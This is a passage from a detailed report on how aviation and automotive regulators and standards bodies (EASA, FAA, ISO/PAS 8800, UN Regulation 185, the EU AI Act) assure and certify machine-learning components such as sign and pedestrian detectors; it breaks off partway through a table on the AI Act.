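For simple parameters such as time of day, developers can use standard statistical tests to compare the data with the expected distribution. For images, EASA describes a "distribution discriminator", a function that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended distribution. It should give a high probability for suitable data and a low one for unsuitable data, and developers can check both without labelling the data. The EU research project MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), which worked on such methods, concluded that completeness must be assessed case by case, with several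 methods and usually a lot of expert judgement.

For safety-related uses, EASA wants a test set that shares no data points with the training and validation sets. This is a weak form of independence for video, because two consecutive frames count as different data points even though they are almost identical. EASA also prefers real test data, with synthetic data as a supplement. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which are networks trained to imitate an existing high-fidelity model. Their test data can come entirely from that model.

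Developers should also be able to follow every data set back to its sources and reproduce each operation on the way.

### A bound on the unknown error

Before training, developers document the model's architecture (LM-01) and the requirements for training (LM-02). The training requirements include the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises), the starting values for the weights and the expected performance on each data set. If developers want credit for the training environment, meaning its hardware and software, they must qualify it (LM-03). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would prefer developers to rely on that environment as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model.

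LM-05 covers training records. LM-07 requires developers to justify their choice of model, which should be neither too simple to capture the pattern nor so flexible that it fits noise in the training data. They must also show that they can reproduce the training.

LM-04, the most ambitious objective, asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap G is the difference between the error measured in development and the error to expect in operation. A bound has the form:

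P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

Suppose the sign detector has an error of 1 per cent in development, with ε = 0.5 per cent and δ = 0.001. The developer could then claim, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the error in operation will stay below 1.5 per cent. This confidence level means that at most one in a thousand of the data sets the developer could have drawn would give a misleading result.

A safety assessor needs exactly this kind of statement, but EASA says that the bounds from statistical learning theory are often too loose for large networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, it points to bounds that developers can get from testing. These don't depend on the size of the model, but they require a large test set in addition to the training data.

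All such bounds assume that operational inputs come from the same distribution as the data, so EASA treats the data's completeness and representativeness as prerequisites for a bound. Even a precise bound calculated under LM-04 is therefore only as reliable as the judgement, made under DM-07, that the images resemble what the camera will capture at real airports.

### From the trained model to the aircraft

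Model verification starts with developers measuring the model's final performance on the test set and passing the result to the safety assessment (LM-09). They also test the model against its requirements and check that every requirement has a test (LM-10), much as they would under DO-178C.

Other objectives have no close equivalent in conventional software. LM-11 concerns the stability of the learning algorithm. A team might change some labels or the random starting weights, train again, and see whether it gets a similar detector. LM-12 concerns the stability of the trained model, for example when sensor noise disturbs the image. For robustness (LM-13), developers test edge cases such as snow and fog, inputs outside the intended distribution, and adversarial inputs. Under LM-14, they check the generalisation bound against the test set.

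If the model falls short, the team corrects the data or the settings and trains again. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, because the team has used it to make a design decision. Collecting a new test set for the sign detector could require sending an instrumented aircraft back to several airports and waiting for snow.

When the model passes, developers record its final description (LM-15) and prepare it for an avionics computer, which usually has much less memory and computing power than the machines used for training. They may remove weights (pruning) or store them with fewer digits (quantisation), and they should then assess the effect (LM-06). Suppose the detector reports a sign at any score above 0.500 and one image scores 0.501. After quantisation the score could be 0.499, and the aircraft would miss a sign the original model had found.

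DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254, still apply to the software and electronics that run the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that checks on individual software and hardware items can't establish whether the installed model is faithful to the trained one, so developers must assess this after integration. To do so, they run the test set a second time, on the converted model. If the developer later changes the platform, the earlier certification doesn't carry over automatically, and an impact analysis has to show which objectives need new evidence.

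The process has no full replacement for code coverage as a way of finding unintended functions. Coverage analysis flags every unexecuted line, even if nobody suspects a problem. Adversarial tests can expose unwanted behaviour in a network, and so can explanation methods such as heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. But these work only if someone tries the right input or looks at the right heatmap. EASA allows for this with AI safety risk mitigation, the part of its framework that deals with the risk that remains when developers can't open the "black box" far enough to meet all the objectives.

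### What legal weight EASA's documents have

The concept paper is not binding, and EASA says that it is not "definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA can still apply it to individual projects by referring to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that sets out how one applicant should deal with a new certification issue. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA has already done this with several manufacturers and equipment suppliers. The concept paper also contains worked examples that partly apply its objectives, including a visual landing system studied with the Swiss company Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing.

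Formal rulemaking began in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA presents as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The notice proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness (DS.AI), with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. These cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon were in the group that helped draft the proposal. EASA's consultation list gives the comment period as 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026.

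DS.AI is a general framework, and EASA intends a second proposal to connect it to the rules for each aviation domain. That will be a large job because, in its terms of reference, EASA lists regulations on subjects from pilot licensing to air traffic management and aerodromes, and expects changes to all the related certification specifications. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal, but in September 2026 AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described it as still to come. At that point, EASA had also not published its responses to the comments on the first proposal.

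EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules or knowledge) and advanced automation. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap.

### What EASA excludes for now

EASA classifies applications by how much authority the system has. At AI Level 1, the system assists and the human acts. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions, but a human oversees and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a human supervises remotely or not at all. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels, which depend on how bad a failure would be. The holding-position warning is Level 1 if it only alerts the pilots and Level 2 if it can also brake.

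The 2024 paper covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA excludes ML components with any part at design assurance level A or B because, it says, there is little experience of using the guidance in operation, and it does not yet know what evidence would be acceptable at the highest levels for some difficult objectives. Unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, can go no higher than level D. A main reason is that LM-04 is even harder to meet without labels. EASA says that when it has more experience, it will revisit its ban on assigning a lower level to parts inside an ML component.

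Under LM-02, applicants must confirm that their system is incapable of online learning, which excludes models that learn in service. The process would be hard to apply to such models, because every objective from LM-08 onwards concerns a finished model.

### The industry's draft standard

The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 would turn much of this into an agreed method. Its central concept is the ML constituent, which developers treat as a single entity for assurance even if it includes several models. An ML constituent may contain several software and hardware items or be part of one item. Its boundary shows where the new process replaces conventional system development and where conventional development resumes.

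SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a first issue limited to supervised learning with models that don't adapt in service, up to level C. Information security and human factors are outside its scope. These limits match EASA's for aircraft, but for air traffic control software, which has its own scale of levels, the draft goes one level higher than EASA's 2024 paper allows.

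The joint committee has worked on AI since 2019. An SAE ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and aimed to publish in June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee's next meeting is on 7 December. Supporting information, example applications and a study of reinforcement learning are to follow by mid-2027.

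Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was worried that the delayed standard might not be ready in time to support its rulemaking. Without the standard, applicants have objectives from EASA but no agreed industry method for meeting them.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA started with applications instead of a framework. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, applicants should use the existing rules and processes unless these are clearly inadequate, and start with narrow functions of low criticality. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and only learned AI is eligible for initial approvals. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the designers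 and developers.

When an applicant proposes something new, the FAA and the applicant settle how to show compliance in an issue paper, a project-specific document. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each characteristic and show that the deployed system meets them. The table pairs the characteristics with the EASA objectives that require the most similar evidence. The pairing is approximate and does not come from either agency.

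| FAA characteristic | Meaning | Nearest EASA objective |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data | LM-09 |
| Behaviour | Outputs for inputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | LM-10, LM-13 |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of the error in use | LM-04, LM-14 |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | LM-04 |
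| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes slightly | LM-12 |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs by the data | DM-07 |

The FAA defines "unintended behaviour" more narrowly than usual. A detector that relies on mown grass to recognise signs does so inside its operational design domain, so under this definition the reliance would show up only as error, and only if the test images included signs without grass.

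### Recommended Cruise Level

The main example of this route is Recommended Cruise Level, the level D function from Collins Aerospace that suggests altitudes to the pilot using a small network instead of a conventional algorithm. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a low-stakes case, which let them concentrate on what kinds of evidence a network needs.

Collins began with a white paper that described the network and its ODD, how the company had collected and curated the data, and which tools and parameters it had used in training. The test results covered accuracy, reliability and compliance with the criteria for an advisory function.

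In the resulting approved issue paper (project number SP06883WI-Q), the FAA accepted a means of compliance under which these kinds of evidence can satisfy the airworthiness requirements for this network. The agreement applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. It covers only the neural network version of this one function, so another company with a different network would have to negotiate its own agreement.

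The agreement is a limited precedent for harder cases. At level D, DO-178C doesn't require traceable low-level requirements or structural coverage, so the agreement didn't have to replace the links that a network breaks. The task was also unusually easy to check, because developers who replace an algorithm with a network can run the original on any input and compare the answers. The developer of a sign detector has no such reference. Bezzecchi and colleagues publish no error rates or acceptance thresholds, and one of the three works for Collins, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the FAA was.

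### Process or finished model

The FAA objects that the draft standard puts too much emphasis on how developers build the model and too little on evaluating the model they deploy. Rushby's formula, from the first section, helps show why this matters more for a network than for ordinary code. Good process evidence for conventional software raises the chance that the software has no dangerous flaw. But if a network has a known miss rate and a miss can lead to an accident, its probability of imperfection is 1, and safety depends entirely on how often the network fails and how the rest of the system handles those failures.

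SAE International and EUROCAE in effect replied in their joint committee's August 2025 presentation to the FAA, which says that system-level requirements govern performance as well as data quality and process. They call their approach performance-based and treat safety in ML as performance at set thresholds with an accepted level of error. They also stress the safeguards around the process, such as the limit at level C and objectives that grow with the severity of a failure.

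They also say that a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which fits badly with the point above. For a network with an accepted error rate, "correct" can only mean that it met the threshold in the tests, so the FAA's concern about how well those tests measure the finished model applies here too.

The FAA is right that a careful process can't make up for a poor result, but process records are still needed to show that a good result is valid. A miss rate of 1 per cent is not reliable evidence if test images leaked into the training set or if the team kept adjusting the network until it passed the test. Only records of how the team collected, divided and used the data can rule this out. The FAA's list includes data completeness, which nobody can assess from the finished model alone.

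Manufacturers usually want approval on both sides of the Atlantic, so they have a practical interest in a settlement. Until there is one, Bezzecchi and colleagues advise them to build modular ML components that can meet whichever agency's requirement is stricter.

### Whether EASA has approved anything yet

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of ML applications by the end of 2025, but there is no public sign of any. In February 2026 Werner and colleagues still wrote that aviation had no certification process for AI-based systems. EASA's September 2026 paper for the heads of the Asian and Pacific aviation authorities lists its concept papers, NPA 2025-07 and the research projects but mentions no approved product (EASA, 2026). EASA may have approved one without announcing it. EASA says that large networks can seldom meet objective LM-04 through theory. Until an approval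 and its evidence become public, nobody outside the projects can tell how strictly EASA applies objectives like this one.

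## How road-vehicle standards handle a component that fails without a fault

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses a woman with an umbrella because she is crossing in front of a low sun. The network gives the box around her a score of 0.41, below the threshold of 0.50, so the car does not brake. An engineer would find no fault, because the camera is intact, the processor computed correctly, and the code matches its specification.

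ISO 26262 offers little help here because it deals with malfunctions, and the next edition will probably not change that. The draft of Part 8, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. Its scope statement still excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. According to a note, other standards can complement the series. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL expected the third edition in 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics it needed to cover. The 2018 edition applies until the third is published.

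Two newer documents cover the missed pedestrian. ISO 21448, a full standard since 2022, deals with systems that are unsafe even though they work as designed. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) explains the three documents through the questions engineers have to answer. Under ISO 26262, engineers ask whether they have implemented the specified function correctly, and under ISO 21448, whether that function is safe enough. ISO/PAS 8800 adds whether they can trust the AI system's decisions.

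### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies and by foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to drive itself.

A functional insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, such as a missing requirement to detect people lying on the road. It can also be a performance limit, such as a network's inability to detect people with umbrellas against the sun, even though the requirements include them. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. The detector's weakness with umbrellas is present on every drive, but it does no harm until someone with an umbrella appears against a low sun.

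In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Under ISO 21448, that omission is an insufficiency of specification, and her crossing was the triggering condition.

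ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an adult crosses in daylight, and tests show that the detector finds her | Area 2: a person with an umbrella crosses in front of a low sun, and tests show that the detector often misses her |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a person in a carnival costume crosses; nobody has tested this, but the detector would cope | Area 3: a person carries a mirror across the road; nobody has thought of this, and the detector would miss him |

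Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a scenario in area 2, they can improve the sensors or the network, restrict the function (for example by lowering the car's speed when the sun is low), or hand control back to the driver. They then retest the scenario, which moves to area 1 if the risk is now low enough.

Area 3 is harder because nobody can list its contents. Developers can only search for unknown triggering conditions, by driving many kilometres or generating scenarios at random, and track how often they find new ones. If the first 100,000 kilometres reveal twelve new conditions and the next 100,000 reveal two, area 3 is probably shrinking, but it may not be empty even if another 100,000 reveal none.

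Retraining a network complicates this scheme. A programmer who repairs one branch of ordinary code can often show that the other branches are unchanged, but retraining the detector on pictures of umbrellas can shift every weight, and the new version may miss cyclists that the old one found. A scenario can therefore move from area 1 back to area 2 even though the retraining was not aimed at it, so the team has to repeat its old tests after every retraining.

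### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 discusses machine learning only in part of an annex, while ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers it at length. A publicly available specification, or PAS, is a provisional document that takes ISO less time to issue than a full standard, and ISO already lists this one for revision. It applies to any AI method but concentrates on machine learning, and it covers some functions outside ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. Hazard analysis remains in the older standards, so engineers determine the detector's ASIL before they turn to the PAS.

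The PAS provides a causal model for tracing an unsafe output back to its source. For the woman with the umbrella, the root cause might be that the training set contained few umbrellas. The resulting error is a score that is too low, and the effect is that the vehicle doesn't brake. Developers derive safety requirements from these causal chains and choose countermeasures for each root cause.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide for the British standards body BSI, sets out what the PAS requires in the main phases of its AI safety lifecycle. Developers first define the input space, which is the range of inputs the component must handle. They then refine the safety requirements received from the vehicle level. Each refined requirement must trace to one of those requirements, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause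 of an insufficiency. If the component meets a requirement in only part of its input space, developers must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. That team can then help address a weakness in low sun, for example, by adding a radar or restricting the function.

Developers can make "safe" testable by breaking it down into safety-related properties of the AI system. ISO takes these from the general AI properties in its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, such as robustness and predictability. For the detector, robustness might mean that it still detects a pedestrian when there are a few raindrops on the lens.

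In the design phase, developers justify their choice of AI technology and select architectural measures, which change the system around the network, for example by adding redundancy, and development measures, which change how the team builds the model. An August 2024 ISO draft lists many development measures, including training for robustness, calibrating the network's confidence scores, and using saliency maps to check which parts of an image the network relies on. Developers must also argue that their chosen combination of measures works and examine how the training computers differ from the computer in the car.

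Data have their own lifecycle, from collection to maintenance. Developers analyse the safety of the data set much as they would for a mechanical part, identifying possible defects, their causes, and the safety requirements the network could violate as a result. Every requirement on the data must trace to a safety requirement on the AI system. As in EASA's process, the documented traceability therefore covers the data but not the network's weights.

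Verification must provide evidence that the component meets its requirements and confidence that it has no unintended functions. Every test case needs a pass/fail criterion. Developers derive the cases with methods from Part 6 of ISO 26262, such as equivalence classes (groups of inputs the software should treat alike) and boundary values (inputs at the edges of those groups). These methods suit a speed limit of 50 km/h, where 49, 50 and 51 are the obvious values to test. They are much harder to apply to images, because a category like "pedestrian in fog" has no clear boundary and a network can give different scores to two images that look alike to a person. After verification, developers validate the component again in the complete vehicle system.

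The PAS covers the period after release, including field data, repeated review of the safety argument, and rules for retraining and redeployment. It also extends ISO 26262's tool checks to the software frameworks developers use to train models.

### No general recipe for low risk

ISO writes that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or the product that would achieve an acceptably low residual risk, because AI has so many uses in cars and the technology changes so quickly. The PAS instead gives principles for a project-specific assurance argument, in which developers explain why their own component is safe enough in their own vehicle.

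This changes the assessor's job. An assessor of conventional avionics at level C can ask for the record for each of 62 objectives. An assessor of the pedestrian detector has to judge whether the miss rate is the right measure, whether its limit is strict enough, and whether the test images resemble the streets where the car will drive. Two competent assessors could reach different conclusions. Conformity with ISO/PAS 8800 means that a component's developers followed the lifecycle and made an argument, so a buyer or regulator who wants to know the risk still has to read that argument.

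An annex contains an example argument for supervised learning. The 2024 draft marks "assurance claim points" in this argument, where developers must also justify their confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. For the detector, one such point would be the assumption that the test images represent the operational design domain.

Joyce and colleagues, of the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, regard the approach as a strength. They write that ISO/PAS 8800 does more than patch AI into a conventional approach, and suggest that other industries, including aerospace, could use it as an interim measure. They also warn that without specified requirements, confidence in a learned component depends heavily on how adequately it was tested.

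### From missed stop signs to a test score

Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, illustrates the PAS with a network that finds stop signs in camera images. The published example leaves out some of the requirements and covers only one pass through the lifecycle, while a real project would need many. It is still useful because it traces one safety concern from the vehicle down to a number on a graph.

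Engineers start with a limit on how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, for which Hawkins gives no figure. They divide this limit by the number of stop signs the car will meet over that distance to get the permissible probability of missing any one sign. They then consider how many frames the camera records as the car approaches, how many detections the decision software needs, and the car's stopping distance in bad conditions. From this analysis they derive safety requirements (SR) for the component, which developers translate into machine-learning requirements (MLR).

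| Step | Requirement or result |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | A maximum number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles (no value given) |
| SR1, missed signs | Correct detection in 95% of frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres |
| SR2, false detections | A limit per frame, set with a figure of 99% |
| SR3, location | Detected position within 1.2 metres of the true position |
| MLR1, performance | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
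| MLR2, robustness | The same score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage to the sign |
| Evidence on fog | The chosen model keeps a score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5 |

Several steps in this chain need more support than the example provides, starting with the step from missed signs to failed frames. Suppose 100 stop signs each appear in 60 frames. SR1 allows failures in 300 of those 6,000 frames. A detector that failed in three frames at every sign would meet SR1, and the car would still stop every time. A detector that failed in all 60 frames at five signs would also meet SR1, but the car would drive past those five signs, which is unacceptable. Failures are likely to cluster like this because successive frames show the same sign in the same light.

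The wording of SR2 is ambiguous. Hawkins requires that, where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Presumably this means that the component must correctly report no sign in more than 99 per cent of such frames, but an engineer could also read it as permitting false detections in almost all of them. Even on the first reading, a component that processes ten frames a second could report a false stop sign every ten seconds, so the decision software must not brake in response to a single detection.

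Developers then combine all three requirements into one score, mean average precision. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. As the threshold falls, recall usually rises and precision usually drops. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision is its mean over all classes of sign. The score also reflects location, because a reported sign counts as correct only if its box sufficiently overlaps the true box.

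A detector that finds 90 per cent of stop signs with no false reports, and misses the other 10 per cent at every confidence threshold, has an average precision of 0.90 and passes MLR1. If these figures come from the frames that SR1 covers, the detector fails SR1, which requires 95 per cent. Hawkins says that developers must justify the 0.90 threshold against all three safety requirements, but he explains how to do so only for location. An assessor should ask for the recall figure separately.

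The data requirements cover relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, the same four criteria as AMLAS, a York method for assuring ML components. The team has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of signs, all taken in Germany, for a car that will drive in the United Kingdom. It removes signs that don't exist on British roads and argues that the camera used for the images, though different from the car's, performs comparably and has the same resolution. Some wildlife warning signs have too few images, so the team merges them into one class.

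To be complete, the images must represent every viable combination of conditions. The requirements list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. An even split between the classes of sign would give each class about 1,200 images, or less than one per combination, before the team sets aside a fifth of them for internal testing. Some combinations aren't viable, since strong glare hardly occurs in dense fog. The team finds too few images with heavy rain and fills the gap with synthetic ones, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. It checks random samples of the generated images, but the evidence for bad weather still depends partly on how well a second AI model imitates rain.

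The network is a version of YOLO, the family of fast detectors also used in the runway-sign classifier. The team starts from a model that worked in an autonomous truck, trains many candidates, keeps those that meet both machine-learning requirements on the internal test data, and picks the one with the best balance between misses and false detections. Choosing the best of many candidates on one test set tends to overstate the chosen model's performance, which is a good reason to check it on separate data. People who took no part in development assembled a separate verification set, with extra images at the extremes of each range and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

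The component is meant to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The team adds increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images, and the selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a setting of 0.5. Hawkins doesn't convert that setting into metres of visibility or compare it with the "high" fog in the requirement, and he gives no figure for human drivers. Developers would have to relate the artificial scale to real fog before using the result in a safety argument. If the model fails too early, Hawkins suggests that they could renegotiate the requirement so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog.

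### What the law requires of automated driving

ISO standards are voluntary, but the European Union has had binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, when it adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. These rules apply to the driving system as a whole, so they don't cover a pedestrian detector that only triggers emergency braking in a car with a human driver.

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk throughout the product's life. According to the regulation's recitals on EUR-Lex, the rules also set criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant scenarios and hazards, and whether its validation results, especially those from simulation, are sound. After approval, the manufacturer must report data from vehicles in use.

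The EU at first limited driverless vehicles to small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type per year. It is lifting that limit first for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds the technical requirements for this use, and a car in valet mode must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path. The amendment also requires manufacturers to make arrangements with suppliers and other organisations involved so that the safety management system covers them. This matters for ML components because a carmaker may buy its detector from another company.

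The United Nations has produced a similar regime for a larger group of countries. In June 2026 its vehicle-regulation forum adopted one set of rules in two forms. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition and whose members include the United States, Canada and China. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

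Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notification dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that it would take effect in roughly one month, which doesn't fit the six-month objection period.

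Under the UN rules, a manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. It must provide:

- an audited safety management system;
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads;
- a safety case that connects the results to the safety claim;
- monitoring and reports once the vehicles are on the road.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. The law thus takes much the same approach as ISO/PAS 8800.

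The audit of the management system mostly yields process evidence. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the authority should check that the company's safety policy covers its principles, organisational structure and commitment to safety, and how it involves staff in a safety culture. A company could satisfy all of this and still have a detector that misses umbrellas, so the safety case has to support the claim that the product itself is safe.

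Countries began discussing changes within months of the vote. Japan has raised the problem of "end-to-end" driving, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Among other concerns, it says that outsiders can't follow such a model's decisions and investigators can't establish the causes of accidents (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). End-to-end models would also create a problem for the method in the BSI example, because if a car has no separate sign detector, engineers have no component to which they can assign a limit of 95 per cent of frames. The Netherlands has proposed a management system for AI that would cover data, model development and changes, and avoid AI test procedures for each product.

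In the United States, the global regulation does not directly affect manufacturers. As Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, each country has to implement it through its own rulemaking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is updating its voluntary guidance. Safety cases are a possible topic, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

### Who chooses the test

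A manufacturer that writes its own safety argument also chooses much of its own test. In the BSI example, the developers choose the score, its threshold, the source of the images and the scale for fog, and each choice could make the result look better. The UN benchmark leaves similar choices to manufacturers. Under a British proposal for the guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would explain how they determine the level of a competent and careful driver, and they could use different approaches.

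In the EU's valet-parking rules, several tests place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path. The Commission defines this as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies it. A manufacturer whose detector overlooks toddlers could in principle specify a taller child, and its car would stop as required in all of these tests.

Defenders of argument-based rules can reply that a product can pass a fixed test and still perform badly outside it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a standard emissions test for years because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. With a trained network, this could happen without anyone intending to cheat. If a regulation prescribed one dummy in one set of clothes, developers would naturally include that dummy in their training images, and a perfect score would be weak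 evidence that the network detects real pedestrians. A written argument at least lets an assessor challenge the manufacturer's choices. Methods for doing this are developing, and *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026), an SAE International paper, describes how to assess the evidence behind each claim in turn.

This reply is convincing only if a competent outsider reads the argument and has the power to reject it. A European approval authority has that power. In the valet-parking tests it sets the pass/fail criteria and can demand additional scenarios, so it could insist on a toddler-sized dummy. Its power is less clear under Regulation 185 because some of the requirements have no matching provisions for assessment, as the United Kingdom pointed out in September 2026. No American authority can reject the argument before a car goes on sale.

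Authorities could also test ML components on images of their own that the manufacturer never sees. Durand and colleagues recommend the same precaution within a company. The manufacturer could still design the component and make its case as it likes, but it would no longer choose every test. The authority would have to replace the images regularly, because the manufacturer learns something about them from each failed attempt.

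## What the EU AI Act requires, and why it reaches cars and aircraft indirectly

The EU AI Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own sectors' rules, and mostly sets out what the European Commission must consider when it writes those rules. The Act's testing powers therefore don't apply to either. Where they do apply, a notified body that is not satisfied with a manufacturer's tests must carry out adequate tests itself. It can demand the training and test data and, as a last resort, the trained model. If these powers covered cars, an assessor could check a pedestrian detector on images that its maker had never seen.

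The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed several of the relevant provisions in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act as it now reads.

### Which systems are high-risk

Nearly all of the Act's engineering requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and Annex III lists these uses. Others are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Article 6(1) sets two conditions for them:

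- the AI system is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product;
- the product has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment before it goes on sale.

A component counts as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers people or property. The 2026 regulation narrowed the first condition, so a component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) determines that purpose. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience and the like don't qualify.

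A pedestrian detector that triggers the emergency brake has a safety purpose. A network that recommends the most economical cruising altitude does not, so it would be a safety component only if a bad recommendation could endanger the aircraft.

The narrowing goes less far than some accounts suggest, because under the new Article 6(1b) a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its maker calls it. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from ERTICO, a public-private partnership for transport technology, describes functions for route optimisation or driver comfort as clearly distinguished from safety-critical controls. That is true of a route planner, but carmakers also sell adaptive cruise control as a comfort feature, and people can die if it fails to slow the car for a queue of traffic.

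### Two lists with different consequences

Annex I has two sections. Section A includes lifts, toys, medical devices and radio equipment. A high-risk system in one of these products must meet the Act's requirements directly, as well as those of the product's own law. Section B includes cars, tractors, trains, marine equipment, aviation and, since July 2026, machinery.

Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from most of the Act. The provisions that still apply are the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mainly amend other laws and set transitional rules. The articles on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test programmes) apply only once the sector's law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. A carmaker that neglects risk management for its pedestrian detector therefore does not breach the Act,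 whereas a lift manufacturer that neglects risk management can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Articles 102 to 109 add almost the same sentence to several sector laws. Under this sentence, when the Commission adopts certain further rules about AI safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act "shall be taken into account". That section (Articles 8 to 15) contains the technical requirements for high-risk systems. The table applies the test to four invented components, assuming that the machine needs third-party assessment.

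| Product and component | Place in Annex I | Who must do what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift: a network sees people in the doorway and holds the doors open | Section A | The manufacturer must meet Articles 8 to 15 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine: a network stops a robot arm when a worker comes near | Section B since July 2026 | The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's | 2 August 2028 |
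| Car: a network detects pedestrians and triggers the brake | Section B | The Commission must take Articles 8 to 15 into account in certain vehicle rules | None |
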